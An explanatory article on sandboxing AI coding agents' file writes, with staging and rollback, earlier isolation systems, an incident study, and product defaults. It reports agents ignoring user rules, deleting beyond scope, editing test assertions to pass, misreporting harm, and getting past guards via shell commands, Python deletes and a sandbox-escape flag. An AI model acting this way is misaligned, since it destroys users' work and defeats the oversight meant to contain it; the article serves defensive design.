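# Sandboxing an AI agent's file writes and discarding its session state

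## What an agent can change and what a sandbox does about it

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a file editor or a command shell. The most common agents on users' own machines write software. Products like Claude Code, Codex and Cursor edit code, run its tests and fix what fails. They work with the user's permissions, so they can delete or overwrite nearly anything the user could. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) collects public reports of agents that erased whole drives and home directories. One remedy is a sandbox, an environment that limits what the agent's programs can read, write and contact. In the form that protects files most, the agent works on provisional copies, a person decides which changes reach the real files, and everything else is deleted with the sandbox when the work ends.

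### One upgrade, step by step

Suppose a developer wants an agent to upgrade the HTTP library in her small web application and run the tests. She starts a program called the harness in the project's directory and types her request. The harness sends the model her request and a description of the available tools. The model can only produce text, so to read a file or run a command, it writes a structured request called a tool call. The harness may ask the developer for permission before it carries out the call. It then sends the output back to the model, which produces its next call. This loop can repeat hundreds of times. A session is one run of an agent on a task, from launch to the end of its work.

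For the upgrade, the session might go like this:

1. The model reads the file that lists the project's dependencies and raises the library's version number.
2. It runs the package manager, which contacts a public registry, downloads the new version and several packages that it needs, puts them in the project's dependency folder, keeps copies in a cache under the home directory, and runs whatever install scripts the packages contain.
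3. It runs the test suite. The suite starts a database server in the background, writes some temporary files, and posts a trial order to a payment company's test service.
4. Two tests fail because the new library has renamed a function. The model edits the source code and runs the tests again, and they pass.
5. It adds a line to a notes file for future sessions (the database must be running before the tests start) and tells the developer that the upgrade is done.

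Most of the changes come from steps 2 and 3. In each, the model issued one short command that didn't name the files it would alter, so the developer couldn't have known which files would change even if she had read the command carefully. Zhong and colleagues give the example of an ordinary build command that runs a malicious dependency's script, which reads the user's SSH key (the secret that logs her in to other machines) and edits her shell configuration.

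### Five kinds of state

What the session leaves behind falls into five kinds, and they do not all end when the session does.

| Kind of state | In the upgrade | After the session, if nobody intervenes |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Version number, source edits, dependency folder, cache, test output | Stay on disk |
| Running processes | The database server | Foreground commands have ended; a background server may keep running |
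| The conversation | The request, every tool call, every result | Gone from the model's view; a transcript stays if the harness saved one |
| Notes for later sessions | The line about the database | Stay, ready for the next session to read |
| Outside services | The trial order | Stays, on someone else's machine |

The conversation is the least obvious thing an agent can change. A model's parameters do not change during a session, so its information about the task is in the text that the harness sends it. That text can become wrong even if no file changes. When a session grows long, harnesses compact the conversation to save space, and Zhong and colleagues found reports of this removing the user's instructions. What happens to the conversation after the session depends on the product. A saved transcript is another file, and it contains whatever the agent read, including any passwords.

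Notes are files too, but they need separate treatment because the agent reads them as guidance in later sessions. An outdated line about the database wastes a few minutes, but a line planted by an attacker could steer the agent in every later session.

The trial order is an external effect, meaning a change outside the sandbox's control, such as a sent message, an API call or a deleted cloud database. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a transaction system for agents' tool calls, and its main distinction is between local and external effects. The system can restore local writes and deletions, but it can only hold back external effects. Once it has released one, all that remains is to record the effect and perhaps compensate for it.

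### Staging, commit and rollback

The same session could instead run in a sandbox that stages its file changes. The developer's real files, outside the sandbox, are the base files. When the model raises the version number, the sandbox puts the new text in a private copy. If the model reads the file back, it sees the new number, but the base file still has the old one. A staged change is a write, deletion or rename that the agent sees as done but that has not reached the base files. With copy-on-write, the sandbox shares the original data for reading and makes a private copy only when something changes, so it doesn't have to duplicate the whole project beforehand.

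At the end the developer looks over the differences. To commit is to apply the staged changes to the base files; to discard is to throw them away and leave the base files as they were. (Git, the version-control program, uses the word "commit" for recording a version in its own history. A Git commit that the agent makes inside the sandbox is itself only a staged change until the developer commits it.)

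A checkpoint is a saved state of the sandbox, and a rollback returns the session to that state. If the sandbox takes a checkpoint after every command and the install in step 2 overwrites a configuration file, the agent can roll back to the end of step 1 and try a different version of the library. The rollback keeps the edit from step 1, which would have been lost if the whole session had been discarded. The base files stay unchanged throughout.

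Rolling back files does not roll back anything else in the table. The database server may still be running with data from the abandoned attempt, and the conversation still contains a message that the install succeeded, so the agent has to learn that the install was undone.

### Three decisions

Every sandbox design must specify where the agent may write. A simple rule is to allow writes inside the project directory and refuse them elsewhere. This breaks step 2 of the upgrade, because the package manager keeps its cache in the home directory. *One-way Isolation* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2005) describes the general choice as restricting a write or redirecting it. A restricted write either returns an error or reports success without saving anything. Because a program that writes a file usually expects to read the same contents later, the paper judges that most non-trivial programs would fail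 under restriction and treats it as a last resort. A redirected write goes to a private copy, and later reads of that file must go to the copy as well.

The fence also leaves everything inside it exposed, including the developer's uncommitted work. Redirecting writes protects files both inside and outside the fence, but it doesn't restrict reading. If an install script reads the SSH key and sends it away, discarding the session won't undo that. A design that redirects writes still needs separate rules for secrets and for the network.

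The second decision is when a write becomes real. Many harnesses make it real at once and ask permission beforehand, which can mean hundreds of prompts in a session. People who face that many tend to approve them without reading, a tendency that goes by the name of approval fatigue. The alternative is to wait for a commit. Chen and colleagues define the moment precisely. A change commits when it becomes durable or externally visible, beyond the reach of the system's automatic rollback. A local change does so when it moves into the real workspace, and an external effect does so when it goes out to a service, a person or a network address. Their rule for a whole task T is

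commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

Cₜ stands for the user's current intent, the authority she has granted and the policy in force at time t; E is the set of external effects; W and D are the local writes and deletions. A task may commit only if it satisfies the current constraints, its external effects are all still pending, and the system can still undo its local changes. The second condition is the hardest to meet. A message to a colleague can wait until the end of the task, but the request to the package registry can't, because the agent needs the reply to continue.

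What survives the end of the session is a separate question for each row of the table. An ephemeral sandbox is destroyed after the session, along with everything in it that wasn't deliberately kept. That removes the staged files, the cache and, if it ran inside the sandbox, the database server. It may also remove the note that the next session needed and the transcript that would have explained a failure. It cannot undo the trial order. A sandbox can also outlast its session. YoloFS, the staging filesystem that Zhong and colleagues built, lets a user leave changes staged for later review, keeps them through a crash, and saves the user's access rules for future sessions in the same project.

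### Where the idea came from

Most of this is older than language-model agents. *Isolated program execution* (Liang, Venkatakrishnan and Sekar, 2003) describes Alcatraz, a Linux tool for running untrusted software. Alcatraz intercepted a program's file operations and sent every change to a "modification cache" that no other process could see. The program's own reads included the cached changes, so its view stayed consistent. When the program ended, the user got a summary of the modified files, could open them in ordinary viewers, and then committed or discarded all the changes. Alcatraz required no modifications to the program or the operating system.

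Two years later, Sun and colleagues in the same Stony Brook group reported that the group's earlier tool could more than double a program's running time, handled file permissions and ownership imperfectly, and had no systematic way to commit changes. Their replacement worked inside the operating system's kernel, with overheads typically below 10%. It used one-way isolation, in which a program reads the real system while its writes go to a private copy. They credit this concept to earlier work on databases and file systems. A virtual machine generally isolates in both directions, so the program inside sees a different machine from the user's, and a trial there may be a poor guide to how the software would behave on the user's own machine. One intended use was testing a software upgrade before applying it to the real system, which is very nearly the task in the example above.

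Sun and colleagues also worked out what should happen when the base files change in the meantime, for example when the developer edits a file by hand while the sandbox holds its own version. They chose a rule under which the outcome must look as if all the sandbox's work had happened in one instant, at commit time. The test is that the first read of each file inside the sandbox must come after its last modification outside, and changing part of a file counts as reading it. A stricter rule would refuse the commit whenever one side had written a file that the other had read or written, which blocks harmless cases, such as a program that read the file after the outside edit was complete. Serializability, the usual standard for databases, is too permissive because it accepts any result that could have come from running the two sets of changes one after the other. If the sandbox modified a file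 and someone outside deleted it, serializability would allow the deletion to come second, and the file that the user has just inspected would vanish on commit.

When the test fails, the user can discard the changes, merge them by hand, or run everything again. The last option is based on the assumption that a second run will have much the same effect as the first. That is reasonable for an installer but less safe for an agent, which may choose different commands the second time.

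*Application-Level Isolation and Recovery with Solitude* (Jain, Shafique and colleagues, 2008) extended the approach to everyday programs such as web browsers and file-sharing clients. Solitude kept each program's private state between runs and let the user set rules for each path. A program could read a file's current contents, read the file as it stood at start-up, or not see it at all. Its writes could stay isolated permanently, wait for a commit, or take effect immediately. In the sample policy for Firefox, downloads and the browser profile wait for a commit, one private file is invisible, and all other writes stay isolated. In case a user committed something harmful by mistake, Solitude logged which programs later touched the committed files and what those programs then changed, so that recovery tools could trace and reverse the damage.

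*Operating System Transactions* (Porter, Hofmann and colleagues, 2009) takes the database idea more literally. It describes TxOS, a modified version of Linux in which a program makes one call to begin a transaction and another to end it, and the operating system applies either all the changes in between or none of them. If an upgrade run this way fails, the user loses only the upgrade, whereas restoring a checkpoint of the whole disk would also erase any other work done in the meantime. Installing OpenSSH in a transaction added 10% overhead.

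An aborted TxOS transaction restored the operating system's state but not the program's own memory, unless the programmer asked for that too, much as rolling back files leaves an agent's conversation unchanged. The prototype did not support networking. Porter and colleagues explain that a program cannot send a message and wait for the answer inside one transaction. If the system holds the message until commit, and the program will not reach the commit until it has the answer, both wait forever. The package download in step 2 involves sending a message and waiting for an answer, as does every request that a harness sends to a model on a remote server, so a transaction of this kind could enclose an agent's file edits but not its whole loop.

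### When the program is an agent

Solitude was designed to protect against malicious software, and Alcatraz was for programs the user had reason to distrust. Sun and colleagues also considered accidents, since they wanted administrators to be able to try out a reconfiguration. With agents, the balance shifts much further towards accidents. Of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, 130 involved a model taking a wrong action and 56 a model failing to follow the user's instructions. Only 21 involved prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. A report can fall into more than one category. Attacks are probably more common than these figures suggest, because public complaints are not a fair sample and a stolen key attracts less notice than an empty home directory, but the gap is still large.

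This changes what the user needs from the sandbox. With a suspicious download, the user can decide once, at the end, whether to keep everything. An agent's session is usually mostly good work with one bad command somewhere in the middle, so checkpoints within the session are useful for undoing that command without losing the whole afternoon's progress. An agent that makes honest mistakes also has a reason to help repair them, unlike malware. Given a list of the files that its last command changed, it may notice a problem and roll back unprompted.

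An agent's mistakes are often in files the user expected it to change, which makes them harder to catch in review. A list of changed files helps reveal edits to files a program shouldn't have touched, but it doesn't show whether an expected edit is wrong. Some of the agents in the reports had changed assertions to make tests pass when they should have fixed the code. In the upgrade, that would show up as an edited test file and a passing suite, so the developer would have to read the edit to catch it.

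Malice also remains a risk, as the poisoned dependency shows. An agent under an attacker's influence would approve its own work if it could, so both Solitude and YoloFS refuse commits from inside the sandbox. In Solitude, only the environment's owner can start a commit, working from the base system, and in YoloFS only the user can.

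## Which agent errors damage files, and why existing guards miss them

### Where the reports came from

Zhong and colleagues collected their 290 reports of agents misusing files from public sources, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues, 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of security flaws. The reports cover 13 harnesses, mainly Claude Code (97), Codex (61), Cursor (37), Gemini (32) and Copilot (28). The researchers excluded duplicate reports of the same event and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

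The researchers classed 158 reports as incidents, which involved confirmed harm, 49 as exploits, in which someone demonstrated a way to attack, and 83 as weaknesses, which are flaws with no demonstrated impact. They analysed 100 reports by hand to define their labels for impact and cause. An agent then labelled all 290, including the first 100 as a cross-check, and the researchers reviewed its output and adjusted the definitions as they went. The paper does not report how often the agent's labels matched the human ones.

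The impact figures exclude the weaknesses, but the cause figures include them. Some of the 290 are feature requests, or complaints that a harness kept asking for permission after the user had told it to stop, and nobody lost a file in those cases. The cause counts therefore show how guards go wrong in general and don't measure each cause's share of the damage.

### What happened to the files

The percentages below describe the 207 incidents and exploits. Each row leaves out reports that don't contain enough information to answer its question, so the denominators differ.

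| Among incidents and exploits with a known... | Result |
|---|---|
| Operation | Overwriting and other bad writes 44%, deletion 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| Location of the harm | Outside the project 42% (system files 15%, the user's other files 14%, secrets 13%) |
| Agent reaction | Carried on as if nothing were wrong 68%, recognised the harm and apologised 21%, made false claims 11% |
| User awareness | Noticed at once 83%, noticed later 10%, never noticed 8% |
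| Recoverability | Unrecoverable 40% (total loss 23%, partial loss 17%), recoverable with substantial effort 29%, easily recoverable 31% |

Bad writes were slightly more common than deletions. In one report, the agent Cline replaced a whole file of credentials with a single variable. In another, Gemini CLI read only part of a large file, then wrote that part back as if it were the whole file. Neither agent issued a delete command, so a guard that looked for one would have missed both errors.

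An agent can also destroy data while following a sensible plan. Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, copied a folder of legal documents from iCloud and then deleted the originals. The copies were empty placeholders for files kept online, and the user lost 110 documents. Since most agents carried on as if nothing had happened, an agent's closing summary is poor evidence that the files are intact.

The row on user awareness is less reassuring than it looks, because people report what they notice. The cases where the victim never noticed came from security researchers, who were mostly describing theft of credentials.

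Git made some recoveries easy, because one command can restore the last committed version of a file. It can't restore uncommitted work, which accounts for some of the partial losses. Git also keeps its history in an ordinary folder inside the project. One agent ran a recursive delete from the wrong directory and removed that folder, along with more than 70 commits that existed nowhere else.

### What the model gets wrong

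Zhong and colleagues found that the model was a cause in 168 of the 290 reports, the harness in 218 and the user in 105. The counts overlap because most failures need more than one thing to go wrong.

The 130 reports of wrong actions, the largest group of model errors, fall into three overlapping kinds. In 76 reports, the model pursued the wrong goal. For example, Claude Code was asked to reorganise a folder and deleted the files it couldn't categorise when it should have archived them, so the user lost years of teaching materials. In 50, the model had roughly the right goal but applied it too widely, as when Copilot was told to delete the files it had created and deleted all the project's code. In 27, the model used a tool incorrectly. One agent tried to delete a folder named "~" without escaping the character, so the shell expanded it to the path of the home directory and the command deleted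 that directory.

In 56 reports the model didn't follow the user's instructions. Users often keep standing rules in a text file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the harness adds to the model's input. In 38 reports the model ignored a rule of some kind. One user's file prohibited `git stash drop`, a command that deletes work the user has set aside. Claude Code ran it anyway and destroyed three days of work. When asked about it, the agent said it gets absorbed in the problem and skips checking the rules, but a model's account of its own behaviour isn't strong evidence about the cause. In 28 reports the harness had dropped the instruction from the conversation when it compacted a long session. A better model alone wouldn't fix that, because the model no longer receives the rule.

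Written rules do have some effect. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) uses "overeager" for agents that take out-of-scope actions on harmless tasks, and notes that users rarely list what is off limits, so the agent has to infer it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, describes tests of this behaviour with 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. When the testers removed the sentence stating the authorised scope from the prompt, Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions rose from 0.0% to 17.1%.

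General advice in a prompt does less than a specific prohibition. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of adding rules about inspecting files first and staying within scope to the prompts of two agents, both running Gemini 2.5 Flash. Unrequested deletions fell from 7.0% to 4.5% of runs with OpenHands but rose from 3.3% to 5.0% with smolagents, and both agents failed more of their tasks. A user loses little by writing down a specific prohibition, but it only makes the forbidden action less likely, so something outside the model has to enforce it.

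Twenty-one reports involved prompt injection. In one, a poisoned web page led Gemini to read a credentials file and send its contents to a server the attacker controlled. The harness restricted access to that file, but the agent got around the restriction with a shell command.

### How agents get past the harness

That shell command is the most common way around a guard, with 77 reports. A harness implements its own file-reading and file-editing tools, so it can check the path on every call and refuse. But when the model calls the shell, the harness starts another program, and the rules for the built-in tools don't apply to the files that program opens. One user of OpenCode, an open-source harness, denied the agent permission to read a `.env` file, which commonly holds a project's passwords. The agent printed the file with `cat` and then overwrote it with a shell redirect. In another report,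 five of the six models available in Cursor tried shell commands to read files on the user's ignore list.

Do and colleagues gave agents narrow editing tools, including one that can change only a single function, and this reduced several kinds of misbehaviour. But the agents still had OpenHands' general editor and the shell, and could make unrequested changes through those.

Harness developers have tried to prevent this damage with filters, which compare the text of a shell command with a list of patterns and then allow the command, refuse it or ask the user. Zhong and colleagues examined six harnesses in early 2026. Copilot's filter had 122 default rules in 5,600 lines of code, Codex's had 120 and Claude Code's had about 150. In 52 reports the filter failed because the text of a command doesn't determine its effect.

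To prevent deletion, a command filter has to recognise `rm`, `unlink`, `find -delete`, Python's `os.remove` and any number of alternatives. Codex blocked `rm` and `git reset` even for users who had granted it full access, and the agent deleted files through Python and its own patching tool. A command's effect also depends on its arguments and the files it reads, and attackers have used arguments to make pre-approved commands run code of their choosing. A longer list of patterns can't solve this, because an agent can write a script and then run it with a command that doesn't include the script's contents.

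A sandbox restricts what a program can do, whatever the command looks like, so it avoids this problem. Sandboxes appear in 41 reports for other reasons, often because they were too strict. Codex's sandbox on macOS stopped common test runners from working, and users responded by switching off all protection. It also blocked access to the graphics processor, which machine-learning work needs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, since each new capability needs configuring. Some harnesses offer to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox, which lets work continue but makes running commands unsandboxed a habit.

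The same sandbox can allow too much access to the files inside it. Cursor's sandbox let programs read the whole disk. An agent printed a configuration file containing an access token for the npm package registry, and the token went to the model with the rest of the output.

Zhong and colleagues also count 130 reports under "rigid policy", which overlap with the failures above. A fixed rule is set in advance, and one that suits one task may not suit the next. Codex, OpenCode and Cursor allowed all writes inside the project by default, which let Codex discard a user's unrelated edits to make its own proposed change look tidy. Stricter rules can fail because users turn them off. One Cursor user switched off delete protection so that the agent could remove some duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

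Some harnesses let users undo an agent's edits. YoloFS's *Study breakdown*, a project web page based on an earlier version of the counts, lists 22 reports in which the undo feature tracked only the built-in tools, so it could not reverse changes made through the shell.

### What the person approving can see

The last guard is asking the user for approval, and it failed in 105 reports. In 80 of them, the user had set the harness to approve actions automatically, usually to avoid the prompts. The setting is easy to choose by accident. A Gemini CLI user clicked "allow always" during a package installation, and the agent then deleted the documents, downloads and desktop files in the home directory.

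People who still receive prompts rarely refuse them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reports a 97% approval rate in Claude Code. The company notes that most of those commands were probably safe, so the rate doesn't prove that people had stopped reading. But it means a dangerous command arrives after a long run of harmless ones.

In 31 reports, the approval prompt gave too little information for careful reading to be enough. Codex sometimes displayed only the first of several chained commands. Even a complete prompt can be hard to assess. When a user asked Codex to replace one word in one file, it generated a script with error handling and a verification step, and offered not to ask again about `sed -i`, which edits files in place. Accepting would have approved such edits to any file.

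Zhong and colleagues also tested this by building 11 small projects in which a routine command, such as a linter or a build, deleted or overwrote files as a side effect. They ran four unmodified harnesses on the projects. Claude Code and Copilot each allowed the damage in 10 projects. Gemini allowed it in nine and never managed to run the command in the other two. Codex asked for approval in all 11, but only because the command had hit a sandbox restriction. Its prompt named the command but not the files at risk, so a user who wanted the task done had little reason to refuse. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones may investigate more, but three of the commands were compiled programs with no source code for the agent to read.

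### How often it happens

The 290 reports don't show how often agents damage files, because people choose what to report and the study doesn't count the sessions that went well. The numbers for each harness don't show which is safer either, because they also depend on how many people use a product and where its users complain. The study ends before the deletions of August and September 2026, and it covers only files, so it leaves out database losses such as those at Replit and PocketOS.

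Session logs provide better evidence on frequency. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 code repositories, whose developers had made the logs public. They used a language model to find episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to its actions, and kept 16,118 after a second check. In 38% of these episodes, the agent had broken an explicit constraint. In 1,372, it had damaged the code, the project or something outside it, an average of one such episode per 15 sessions. Only 11 of these were hard to reverse, about one per 1,900 sessions.

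Where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the harm in public reports was recoverable, they found that 40% was not, compared with less than 1% of the damaging episodes in the logs. Part of the gap comes from differing definitions of damage, since about three-quarters of the damage in the logs was to code or task state, such as a broken build, which a developer can usually repair. Selection probably explains much of the rest.

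Tang and colleagues counted only what a developer objected to in the conversation, so their count omits any lost file that nobody missed or that someone quietly restored. Developers who publish their logs may also not be typical. The severity labels are unreliable too. In a sample of 100 episodes, the model's label matched the settled human label 64% of the time, and two human annotators agreed with each other on 71%. Because there are so few severe cases, a handful of mislabelled episodes would change the rate considerably, and the figure of one in 1,900 is accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

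Benchmarks give much higher rates because their designers choose tasks where errors are likely. Do and colleagues recorded unrequested deletions in up to 24% of file-management runs, and in 12% for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. Some of those runs required the agent to work out which file didn't belong in a package and delete it, and agents that skipped the analysis deleted the wrong one. The same Claude Code setup made no unrequested deletions in the code-writing tasks. *SNARE* (2026), which builds scenarios to provoke overeager behaviour, reports unauthorised actions in 19.51% of harmless tasks. These rates are useful for comparing agents and guards, but they don't predict how often an ordinary session will go wrong.

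For someone deciding whether to build a sandbox, what the severe cases damaged may matter more than their exact number, because a sandbox that protects only source files would miss much of the worst harm. Of the 11 hard-to-reverse episodes in the logs, five affected something external and four affected the state of the project, for example through an unapproved release. Terminal sessions also had a larger share of damage beyond the code than code-editor sessions did. Tang and colleagues suggest that this is because terminal agents more often deploy software, use version control and call outside services.

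### What a sandbox has to provide

Zhong and colleagues draw three requirements from their study. The first is that after each command, the agent and the user should be able to see which files it created, changed, deleted or tried to read. The system has to get this list from the file operations, since neither the text of the command nor the agent's summary can supply it.

Changes should also be reversible, including those a script makes through the shell, so that the user doesn't have to judge a command before it runs.

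The system must block some accesses, such as reading a password, before they happen because they can't be undone. The rule should apply to the file's path so that it covers requests from built-in tools, `cat` and Python scripts. If the system asks permission only for accesses like these and allows reversible changes, it can protect secrets without interrupting every edit.

The sandbox has to cover every file the agent can reach, because 42% of the harm fell outside the project. The agent must also not be able to switch it off. One report describes Claude Code leaving its sandbox through a flag on its own shell tool, without prompting the user, who had approved shell commands in advance. Users need to be able to change the sandbox's rules while the agent works, since nobody can list beforehand every file a task will need. The sandbox also has to work with the user's existing disk and tools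 and add little delay. The reports include many people who turned off a guard because it got in the way of their work.

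## Choosing how strongly to isolate the agent

A sandbox can be anything from a few rules on one process to a separate computer in a data centre. The more it shares with the host (the user's machine outside the sandbox), the more a mistake or an attack inside it can reach. Stronger isolation generally takes more setup, because the compilers, databases and packages the agent needs must be available inside the sandbox.

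### From process rules to a remote machine

All of these levels except the last depend on the host's kernel, the core of the operating system. A program must make a system call to a kernel to open a file or a network connection.

| Level | What enforces the limit | What it shares with the host | Start-up cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules on a process (Landlock, bubblewrap, Seatbelt) | The host's kernel | Kernel, installed programs, real files | Very little, since it only launches a process |
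| Container (Docker, Podman) | The host's kernel | Kernel and any mounted folders | Building or downloading an image once, then little |
| Container with gVisor | A second kernel that runs as an ordinary program | Mounted folders, and the host's kernel at one remove | As for a container, after installing gVisor |
| Small virtual machine (Firecracker) | A hypervisor and the processor's virtualisation features | Hardware and any shared folders | Booting another kernel |
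| Remote machine | Separate hardware or the cloud provider's own isolation | Whatever the user uploads or connects | Obtaining a machine, copying the project, installing its dependencies |

On macOS, harnesses run commands under Seatbelt, the built-in sandbox, with a profile of permitted paths and network access. On Linux, two common tools are Bubblewrap and Landlock. Bubblewrap starts a command in new namespaces, which are private views of the system. These hide other programs' processes, and can also make most folders read-only or absent and remove network access. Landlock attaches file rules directly to the process without creating a private view. Vaughan (2026) calls it lighter but less comprehensive in *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals*. Harnesses often add seccomp, which filters system calls.

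The tools a product uses can change. Willison (2025) found in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* that Codex used Landlock and seccomp on Linux, and Zhong and colleagues also list Landlock for Codex. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* now gives bubblewrap and seccomp as the default. According to OpenAI, Windows has no ready equivalent, so Codex uses its own sandbox there. Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't run on native Windows.

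Every program that a command starts inherits its process rules. In the HTTP library upgrade, they would cover the package manager and the install scripts it runs. They would also have limited the damage when an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the home directory instead. With writes confined to the project, the agent could have deleted only the project's files, and only if the project was stored in the home directory.

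A container normally starts from an image, a packaged set of system files and programs. The image doesn't include the user's home directory, so an install script in the container can't read the user's SSH key unless someone mounts the folder that holds it. Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* describes the overhead as minimal after the first build. But Gemini CLI mounts the project at its usual path, so a bad edit in the container changes the real file immediately.

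A careless mount can undo the agent's isolation from the host. The most dangerous thing to mount is Docker's control socket, because any program that can use it can start a new container with the host's folders attached. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* warns that allowing this socket effectively grants access to the host. People who run Gemini CLI inside a container and also want its sandbox have to share the socket, because the harness uses it to start a second container alongside the first. The protection then comes from the second container, since the outer one is no longer a real barrier.

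Ordinary containers share the host's kernel, and a flaw in that kernel can let a program escape its container. gVisor puts a second kernel between the container and the host. It intercepts the container's system calls and handles them itself, so malicious code has far less of the host kernel to attack. Intercepting the calls takes time, so builds that open thousands of small files may slow down. Google calls gVisor the strongest isolation available for Gemini CLI, but it runs only on Linux and the user has to select it.

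A virtual machine runs its own kernel. Firecracker runs microVMs, which are small virtual machines that emulate few devices so that they can start quickly. Docker Sandboxes, a product for running agents, gives each agent a microVM with a private Docker Engine, so the agent can build containers without the host's Docker socket. The product also syncs the workspace with the user's machine, so Docker's claim that the setup leaves "no path back to the host" is reasonable for the hardware boundary but not for files.

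On a remote machine, the agent works on a copy of the repository and can't touch the user's disk, so uncommitted work on a laptop is safe. The remaining risk is to whatever the remote machine can contact. In Claude Code's web version, the user's GitHub token stays outside the sandbox. A proxy checks each Git operation, for example to confirm that it pushes only to the configured branch, and then attaches the token. Codex's cloud version installs dependencies during a set-up phase with network access, then removes any secrets and, by default, runs the agent offline. This works when the dependencies are known beforehand, but it would block the library upgrade, because the agent changes the version number after set-up has finished.

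For honest mistakes, the choice of what to share with the agent matters more than the strength of the barrier. If the project is mounted with write access, an agent in a microVM can delete the same project files as an agent in a plain container. The microVM's stronger barrier helps against code that attacks the kernel, such as a malicious dependency. Since mistakes far outnumber attacks in Zhong and colleagues' reports, a developer working on her own trusted code will probably gain more from mounting fewer folders than from choosing stronger isolation. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* advises developers who run code for many customers to use isolated compute, such as virtual machines, with separate environments for users who must not share data.

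### Which processes are inside

A strong barrier protects nothing from a program that runs outside it. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start. Anthropic lists three things that still run directly on the host:

- The built-in tools for reading and editing files.
- Hooks, which are commands that the harness runs automatically at set points, such as after an edit.
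- MCP servers, separate programs that give the model extra tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol.

In the upgrade, package installation and tests would run inside the sandbox, while the model's source code edits would go through the built-in editor outside it. The editor is a modest risk because the harness can check the path on each call. Tool servers are a bigger risk because one that connects to the company's database could delete a table even if the shell sandbox tightly restricts files. Anthropic therefore considers the shell sandbox insufficient for fully unattended work.

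Copilot's local sandbox began similarly, with a June preview that GitHub (2026) described as focused on shell commands. By autumn it could also cover tool servers and language servers, the background programs that analyse code for an editor. But according to Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*, the agent's own read, edit and write tools in VS Code remain outside the process sandbox.

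The alternative is to enclose the whole agent, which doesn't require a container or virtual machine. Anthropic's sandbox runtime does this with the same Seatbelt or bubblewrap rules that it uses for single commands. But the harness's login, settings and connection to the model then have to be available inside the sandbox. OpenAI warns that when Codex runs with full access in a development container, code in a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials. Docker Sandboxes reduces that risk by keeping credentials on the host and supplying them through a proxy, as Docker describes for Cursor's agent.

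Claude Code has to write to its own configuration folder while it works. If the session can change every file there, it can add a hook or a tool server that runs without the sandbox at the next launch. Anthropic's runtime blocks some of these paths automatically and leaves the user to block others. On Linux, the runtime builds its list of blocked paths only at launch, so the list doesn't cover a repository that the agent creates later.

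Programs outside the sandbox may also run files that the agent wrote inside it. In examples from Zed, a code editor with its own agent sandbox, an agent can add a Rust macro that the editor's language server executes automatically, or change a `Makefile` that the developer later runs in her normal terminal. Zed protects the repository's `.git` folder, but an agent can create a submodule, a repository nested inside the first, and control the settings that Git reads from it. Using a remote machine only delays this risk, because a malicious `Makefile` is just as dangerous when the developer downloads the agent's branch and runs the file.

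### File limits and network limits

File restrictions and network restrictions depend on each other. If an agent can read the user's SSH key and contact any server, it can send the key out without changing any files. If its network access is restricted but it can write anywhere, it can add a command to the user's shell configuration. That command runs with the user's full network access the next time the user opens a terminal. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) makes this argument for having both.

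Many sandboxes restrict writing much more than reading. By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can write only to the working directory but can read almost the whole computer, including `~/.ssh` and Amazon cloud credentials. Users have to block access to these themselves. Commands also inherit the harness's environment variables, which often contain passwords or access tokens. If the agent reads a secret, the harness sends it to the model's provider as part of the conversation, and limits on the sandbox's network can't prevent this.

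Sandboxes usually limit network access by blocking direct connections and sending requests through an outside proxy, which checks each hostname against a list of allowed hosts. Claude Code's proxy checks the name but does not decrypt the traffic, so it can't tell a package download from an upload of the developer's files to the same host. Allowing `github.com` lets the agent fetch source code, but an attacker could also use the site to receive those files. Anthropic also says that a program may be able to reach unlisted hosts through domain fronting, in which it names a permitted host but directs the encrypted request to another one. A company can install its own proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic, but then every tool in the sandbox has to accept that proxy's certificate.

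The local network needs its own rule, because a developer's machine may run databases and administration pages that have no password. Codex's optional network proxy blocks local and private addresses by default, including public hostnames that resolve to them. OpenAI describes this protection as best-effort against hostnames that change their address after the check. Blocking local connections can also break tests. In Copilot's sandbox on Linux, a program can't connect directly to a server on the host, so a test that relies on the developer's existing database will fail.

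### What four products do by default

As of autumn 2026, OpenAI, Google, Cursor (*Run Modes*) and GitHub (*Using local sandboxing*) document quite different default isolation settings for agents on the user's own machine.

| Product | Sandbox in use | Where commands may write | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | By default | Workspace and temporary folders, but not `.git` | Off |
| Cursor | By default, for shell commands that can run in it | Workspace and temporary folders, except some Git and editor settings | Package registries and other developer sites on a built-in list |
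| Gemini CLI | When the user enables it | Project folder | Open in the default macOS profile |
| Copilot CLI | When the user enables it | Working directory, temporary folders, Git data and some caches | Internet open, local network off |

During the library upgrade, Codex would ask for approval before downloading the package and again before the tests posted the trial order to the payment company. Cursor's allowlist includes the main package registries, so the download would succeed, but the trial order would fail unless the developer had added the payment company's address. The agent could then try to rerun the tests outside the sandbox. Gemini CLI's macOS profile and Copilot CLI would place no network restriction on either request, even with the sandbox on.

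Codex makes the `.git` folder read-only, which would have stopped the recursive delete that destroyed one project's Git history. It also means the agent can't make a Git commit without leaving the sandbox. Copilot CLI instead keeps Git data writable. Codex also checks for version control when it starts, and recommends read-only access if the folder has none.

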